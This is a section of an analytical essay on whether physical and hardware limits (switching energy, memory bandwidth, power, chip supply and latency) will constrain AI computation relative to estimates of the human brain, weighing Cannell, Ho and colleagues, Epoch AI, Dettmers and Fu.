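Transistor size affects the estimate through the length of the wires. Ho and colleagues assume that each switch has to charge a wire about five gate pitches long. They allow the pitch to range from 38 nanometres, the IRDS projection for 2037, down to 2.5 nanometres, which would need gates about half a nanometre long. Nothing on imec's roadmap comes near a pitch that small. If the pitch stays at 38 nanometres and the other inputs take the middle of their ranges, the ceiling falls by a factor of about 2.5, to some 80 times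 the H100's efficiency. Also requiring 100 k_BT for every switch lowers it to about 65 times. A limit on transistor size therefore lowers the ceiling, perhaps by a factor of three.

Epoch AI's *AI energy use* finds that AI hardware has become about 40% more efficient each year. At that pace, chips would reach a ceiling of 65 times the H100's efficiency in the mid-2030s and one of 207 times around 2038. Epoch AI's older data show efficiency doubling only every three years, which would delay these dates to the early and mid-2040s.

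The ceiling applies only to processors that compute digitally, keep memory separate from logic and dissipate the energy of every switch. It also has a limited effect on total cost. Ho and colleagues calculate that five years of electricity for an H100 cost about $3,000 at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, a tenth of the chip's $30,000 price. That share will rise if chips get cheaper and electricity does not.

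### Whether the brain is near the limit

Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* makes the best energy argument for the sceptics, although Cannell does not share their conclusion. It argues that the brain is already within about a factor of ten of what physics allows for a computer of its size. If so, machines could match the brain only when conventional chips are close to their limits, and could not go far beyond it.

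Cannell estimates the energy needed to send a bit along a wire by dividing the wire into 1-nanometre tiles, about the wavelength of a 1-electronvolt electron, and assigning one electronvolt to each tile. That gives about 100 femtojoules per bit for each millimetre (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules). The brain has something like a billion metres of wiring carrying an average of about 10 bits a second, which takes about 1 watt. An 8-bit analogue multiplication uses 100,000 charge carriers at 0.1 electronvolts each, so 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ multiplications a second take roughly another 0.1 to 1 watt. Cannell puts the brain's actual power at 10 watts, not far above the sum.

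The brain's slowness is also consistent with an energy limit. Cannell argues that a copy of the brain running a thousand times faster would give off about 10 kilowatts of heat from a surface the size of a head, and one running a million times faster would give off about 10 megawatts.

The weak point in Cannell's argument is the charge per tile. The capacitance formula gives about 200 femtojoules for a millimetre of ordinary wire at 1 volt, which is close to Cannell's figure. But the energy falls with the square of the voltage, so at 0.1 volts it is 2 femtojoules, a fifth of the minimum Cannell allows at that voltage. The agreement at 1 volt seems to reflect the voltages engineers have chosen more than a law of nature.

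The estimate for synapses depends on 8-bit precision. Cannell acknowledges that most synapses are much less precise, but argues that the precise ones account for most of the energy. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) puts the brain at 10¹⁸ operations a second, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation. That is about 80 times less than Cannell's minimum for one 8-bit multiplication, so either the brain performs far fewer operations than that or most of them are very crude.

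Even if Cannell is right about the brain's efficiency, a brain that makes the best possible use of 20 watts does not limit what a machine can do with a gigawatt. Cannell accepted that the GPUs of 2021 already had about the brain's arithmetic speed, though they used around 30 times its power, and thought their main handicap was memory.

### Why moving data costs more than arithmetic

To send a bit along a wire, a chip has to charge the whole wire, so the energy needed grows with distance. In the figures that Ho and colleagues collected, a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules, sending one bit across a chip takes 0.6, and reading one bit from external memory takes about 5. Fetching a 16-bit number from external memory takes about 80 picojoules, more than 500 times the energy of one 16-bit operation.

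A chip can avoid most of this energy use by using each number many times after fetching it. In training, a program multiplies thousands of words by the same parameters, which spreads the energy of each fetch over many operations. When a model writes an answer for one user, it produces one token at a time and uses every parameter once per token. For a model with 10¹² 8-bit parameters, memory access takes 40 joules per token, while arithmetic takes 0.8 joules at 4 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation.

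The time spent waiting for data is just as serious a limit. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a program for modelling AI hardware, gives the example of a 70-billion-parameter model that must write a token every 50 milliseconds. At two bytes per parameter, the chip has to read 140 gigabytes for each token, or 2,800 gigabytes a second. That is 1.4 times the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's A100. The arithmetic needs only 2.8 trillion FLOP/s, less than 1% of what an A100 can do. For a smaller model, the program predicts that 10% more bandwidth would shorten the wait for each token by 8.8%, while 10% more FLOP/s would make no difference. Companies get round this by serving many users in one batch, so that each parameter fetched is used for all of them, but each user then waits somewhat longer.

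For decades, arithmetic speed grew faster than memory bandwidth. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that the 64-bit speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. Ma and Patterson expect the gap to keep growing. Whether it has grown since 2022 depends on the number format used to measure arithmetic speed. The table uses the top speed of each generation of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips that sit beside an accelerator.

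| | H100 (2022) | Rubin (2026) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 4.1 | 16.4 | 4.0 times |
| FP16 speed (petaFLOP/s) | 0.99 | 4.0 | 4.0 times |
| 8-bit speed (petaFLOP/s) | 1.98 | 17.5 | 8.8 times |
| FP16 operations per byte of bandwidth | 240 | 244 | none |
| 8-bit operations per byte of bandwidth | 480 | 1,070 | 2.2 times |

Memory bandwidth kept pace with computing speed in FP16 but fell behind by a factor of 2.2 in 8-bit arithmetic, because Nvidia added low-precision arithmetic units much faster than it added bandwidth.

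Keeping pace has been expensive. Ma and Patterson report that HBM became 35% more expensive per gigabyte between 2023 and 2025, while the price of ordinary memory fell by almost half between 2022 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* finds that the four largest designers of AI chips spent $52 billion on components in 2025, up from $22 billion in 2024, and that HBM accounted for about two thirds of the increase. The chipmakers Cerebras and Groq tried to avoid external memory by filling very large chips with SRAM, but language models became too large to fit and both companies had to add it.

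Memory determines how many chips a machine needs if it stores every synapse. The brain's synapses would take up 60 to 600 terabytes. A Rubin GPU's eight HBM stacks hold at most about 550 gigabytes in total, so the machine needs roughly 110 to 1,100 Rubins. A single Rubin has enough arithmetic for 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Cannell found much the same imbalance in 2021, when a brain-sized network needed about 1,000 GPUs to fit into memory. Those GPUs could run 1,000 copies of the network at once, but moving data would take far more energy per copy than a brain uses.

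The machine would also be slow at some kinds of simulation. At 16.4 terabytes a second, a Rubin takes about 34 milliseconds to read its full memory once, so a program can update every synapse at most 30 times a second. A simulation that updates every synapse 1,000 times per simulated second would run more than 30 times slower than real time. A program that reads a synapse only when a spike arrives, about once a second or less, would have bandwidth to spare if it could fetch numbers scattered across memory as quickly as adjacent ones.

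### A forecast that memory would stop AI

A 2023 essay in Asterisk gave the most pessimistic projection for memory. Memory bandwidth, it reported, had grown only 30-fold in twenty years, compared with 90,000-fold for FLOP/s. Even well-run training left GPUs idle about 40% of the time, so a six-month run spent about two and a half months moving data. If AI companies would tolerate no more than a doubling of that time, the essay estimated, the computation used for training could grow only threefold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040, a world that "looks like getting GPT-5 in 2040." The essay presented this as one scenario and listed several ways out, including FlashAttention, an algorithm that had tripled the training speed of GPT-2 by reading memory less often.

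OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Version numbers are weak evidence because companies choose them freely, but the essay's forecast for training computation was just as far off. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate it grows by a factor of 125 in three years, whereas the essay predicted a factor of three over seven years.

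Both of the essay's factors come from extending the old trend in memory bandwidth, a 30-fold increase in twenty years, by seven and seventeen years. Every accelerator comes with its own memory, so a company that buys twice as many chips gets twice the bandwidth, but the calculation treats bandwidth as shared by the whole machine. Epoch AI estimates that the combined memory bandwidth of all AI chips shipped since 2022 is 70 million terabytes a second and is growing 4.1-fold a year. Adding chips also increases the traffic between them, which is a real but separate limit.

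### Power, chips and latency up to 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated how large a single training run could be by 2030 under each of four limits. The table leaves out the fourth limit, the supply of training data, because it is not a hardware limit.

| Limit | What could be available by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
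| Chip manufacturing | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Latency | today's networks | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency limits training because some steps have to wait for others. Data pass through a model's layers in order and then back again before the program can update the parameters, and signals between chips take time on every pass. A company can process more text in each pass, but beyond a certain batch size the extra text improves the model little. The latency limit is at least 15 times the 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP that Epoch AI considered feasible overall. Epoch AI expected power to run out first, followed by chips.

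A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP equals the computation of 200,000 brains working for 30 years at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each. At Dettmers's estimate of 10²¹ FLOP/s, a single brain would do five times the run's computation in 30 years.

The estimate for power has so far looked cautious. Epoch AI calculated that, even with more efficient chips, shorter number formats and longer runs, a run of this size would need about 6 gigawatts, roughly 200 times what Meta's Llama 3.1 used. By late 2026 the largest sites were approaching 1 gigawatt, and the record for a single site had been doubling every ten months. If that continues, one site would pass 5 gigawatts in late 2028, two years ahead of the 2030 estimate. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, although that power will be spread over many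 sites and partly used to serve customers.

There are still reasons to expect growth in computing power to slow, though none of those below is a limit on how small a transistor can be. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes that xAI built its first Colossus cluster in 122 days, whereas Meta expects to take four to five years to build a site of more than 1.5 gigawatts. AI chips are also starting to take up a larger share of the world's most advanced factories. In November 2026, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data centres, called construction for 2027 "largely locked in" but saw a long freeze on permits in Texas as the biggest risk to the American build-out in 2028. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* judges that growth can continue until 2030, and lists investors losing confidence, tighter regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely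 reasons it might not.

### Dettmers against Fu

Dettmers's *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025) gives the most general form of the memory argument. He writes that useful computation requires moving distant information to where it is needed and then combining it. Smaller transistors make the combining much more efficient but help far less with the moving. He gives the example of a processor's on-chip memories, which all use the same kind of circuit, though the larger ones are slower because they are further away. He says a designer could easily build a chip with 10 exaflops, but no memory could supply data fast enough to keep it fully used.

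From this he concludes that GPUs "maxed out in performance per cost around 2018". Later gains came from features that designers can add only once, such as 16-bit arithmetic, tensor cores, HBM, and then 8-bit and 4-bit formats. He expects improvements in rack layout to run out in 2026 or 2027. He adds that linear progress in AI takes exponentially more resources. Better GPUs used to meet this demand, but without them companies have to spend more money and use more electricity, which he says leaves "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling". He sees the same kind of limit in biology, where a larger human brain would need more energy than a pregnant woman could supply.

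Dan Fu replied a week later. Fu's employer, Together AI, summarised the reply in *Yes, AGI Can Happen* (2025). Its main point is that much of the computing power of existing chips goes unused. Leading training runs used only about 20% of their chips' peak FLOP/s, and chips running finished models often used less than 10%. Fu also argued that models lag behind hardware, because those on sale in late 2025 had been trained on older chips and the clusters with more than 100,000 of the newest GPUs had yet to produce any models. Together AI sells computing power and software that makes GPUs run faster, so it has an interest in this view.

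Chips sit idle largely because they are waiting for data, so the unused capacity Fu describes and the memory problem Dettmers describes are largely the same problem. Fu and Dettmers disagree about whether engineers can fix it. Going from 20% to full use would increase computing power fivefold, and that gain can happen only once. At 20% use, half the share assumed earlier for training, matching a brain estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s takes two of the 2.5-petaFLOP/s accelerators, and matching 10¹⁷ takes 200.

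The hardware of 2026 is mostly evidence against Dettmers's view of GPUs. Rubin has four times the H100's memory bandwidth and is four times as fast in FP16, a format Nvidia was already using for AI in 2016. Both have therefore doubled every two years without a new number format. Part of the gain comes from using two dies instead of one, which does little to lower the cost of each operation. In Epoch AI's 2023 data, which end with the H100 generation, FP32 speed per dollar doubled every 2.1 years in GPUs used for AI, with no help from shorter formats. The latest FP32 figures fit Dettmers's view better, since Rubin's ordinary cores are less than twice as fast as the H100's after four years. Rubin's 8-bit and 4-bit gains are also the kind he says will run out.

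It is too early to judge his forecast of one or two more years of scaling, because that period ends between December 2026 and December 2027. Scaling has continued so far. According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), the head of Nvidia said that OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips, the generation Fu was waiting for, and that 400,000 more GPUs would come online next.

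Whether Astra refutes the title of Dettmers's essay depends on how AGI is defined. Huang declared that AGI had arrived, but the organisation behind the ARC-AGI tests disagreed. It published a score for Astra of 99.9% with OpenAI's supporting software and 62.7% with its own standard software. Dettmers's definition includes physical work, which a language model cannot do by itself.

*AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (Lockwood, 2026) describes a case that supports him better. In February 2025 OpenAI released a very large model that it had struggled to train. It announced the model's retirement two months later and had shut it down by July. A bigger training run therefore does not guarantee a product worth its cost. Fu's claim about waste also has support. NVIDIA reports that software alone raised the performance per watt of one model, DeepSeek V4, by up to five times in a single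 month, although this is a vendor's best-case figure.

### Computers that work differently

Mamaluy and colleagues set a target of 1 to 100 femtojoules per operation for hardware beyond today's digital chips. The brain falls within this range, using 20 femtojoules per operation if it performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. They argue that better digital switches alone cannot reach the target, because even the most efficient 8-bit multiply-add uses about 100 femtojoules in logic, before counting the energy needed to move data. They favour analogue circuits that replace thousands of switching events with a few movements of charge. On paper, such circuits reach the target at the level of single devices. However, they need transistors designed for smooth amplification, and chipmakers have spent six decades refining transistors to switch cleanly between on and off.

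Computing inside the memory chip reduces the energy spent moving data, but movement still uses most of the total. UPMEM, a company that puts small processors on memory chips, reported that an operation on 64-bit numbers takes 170 picojoules on its chips and 3,010 on a conventional server. Moving the data accounts for 150 picojoules on UPMEM's chips and 3,000 on the server. The arithmetic itself takes 20 picojoules on UPMEM's chips, twice as much as on the server, because memory factories produce poorer logic. Similarly, *Sangam* (2025), a design for running language models in this way, uses only 5 to 20% of its energy for computation and communication, and the rest for access to the memory cells.

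Ma and Patterson, who work at Google, doubt that data centres will adopt processors inside the memory for language models. Software would have to split the model into pieces of 32 to 64 megabytes that rarely exchange data, which they have found too hard in practice. They prefer a processor on a separate chip directly beside or beneath the memory. This gives 2 to 5 times the usual bandwidth per watt, compared with 5 to 10 times for processors inside the memory. However, the pieces can be about a thousand times larger.

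Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain's spiking neurons and compute only when a signal arrives. Mamaluy and colleagues point out that existing ones are made of ordinary digital transistors, so they can't exceed those transistors' physical limits. These chips save energy by skipping unnecessary work and moving less data, so the savings depend on the task. GPUs are still better for training large models, which keeps almost every number in use, because neuromorphic chips process too little data at once.

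Reversible computing could in principle avoid every limit in this section that comes from discarded energy. Ho and colleagues left it out of their estimate because it would require a thorough redesign of the circuits, and all their signals would have to arrive in step. Lent also concedes that very gentle switching may be too slow for ordinary silicon.

### A brain's work on a brain's power

The energy limits matter most if the goal is a machine that matches the brain's low power use as well as its capability. The table gives the power needed for 16-bit arithmetic alone, first at the accelerator's 4 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation and then at the typical limit that Ho and colleagues calculated, 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules.

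| Estimate of the brain (FLOP/s) | Brain's energy per operation at 20 watts (joules) | Power with a current accelerator | Power at the conventional ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 4 watts | 0.03 watts |
| 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 400 watts | 3.4 watts |
| 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 40 kilowatts | 340 watts |
| 1.075 × 10²¹ | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 430 megawatts | 3.7 megawatts |

A data centre can meet any of the power figures for current accelerators. Even 430 megawatts is less than half of what the largest sites draw. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, it costs about $380 million a year, which is small beside the roughly $15 billion for the chips.

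Transistor size matters if a machine is limited to 20 watts. With the gate pitch stuck at 38 nanometres and each switch using 100 k_BT, the minimum power needed for 10¹⁵ FLOP/s rises from 3.4 watts to about 11. A 20-watt machine would then reach roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, or about 3 × 10¹⁶ in 4-bit arithmetic. Someone who estimates the brain's computing power at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s could therefore reasonably argue that conventional chips will never match it on the same power.

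Memory access would limit such a machine sooner if it worked as the brain does. Reading a 5-bit synaptic strength from external memory for each of the 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes that reach the synapses every second would take between 250 watts and 25 kilowatts at 5 picojoules per bit, excluding arithmetic. The brain avoids this energy use by storing each strength in the synapse that uses it. A 20-watt machine would also have to store strengths where they are used, even if its transistors were smaller.
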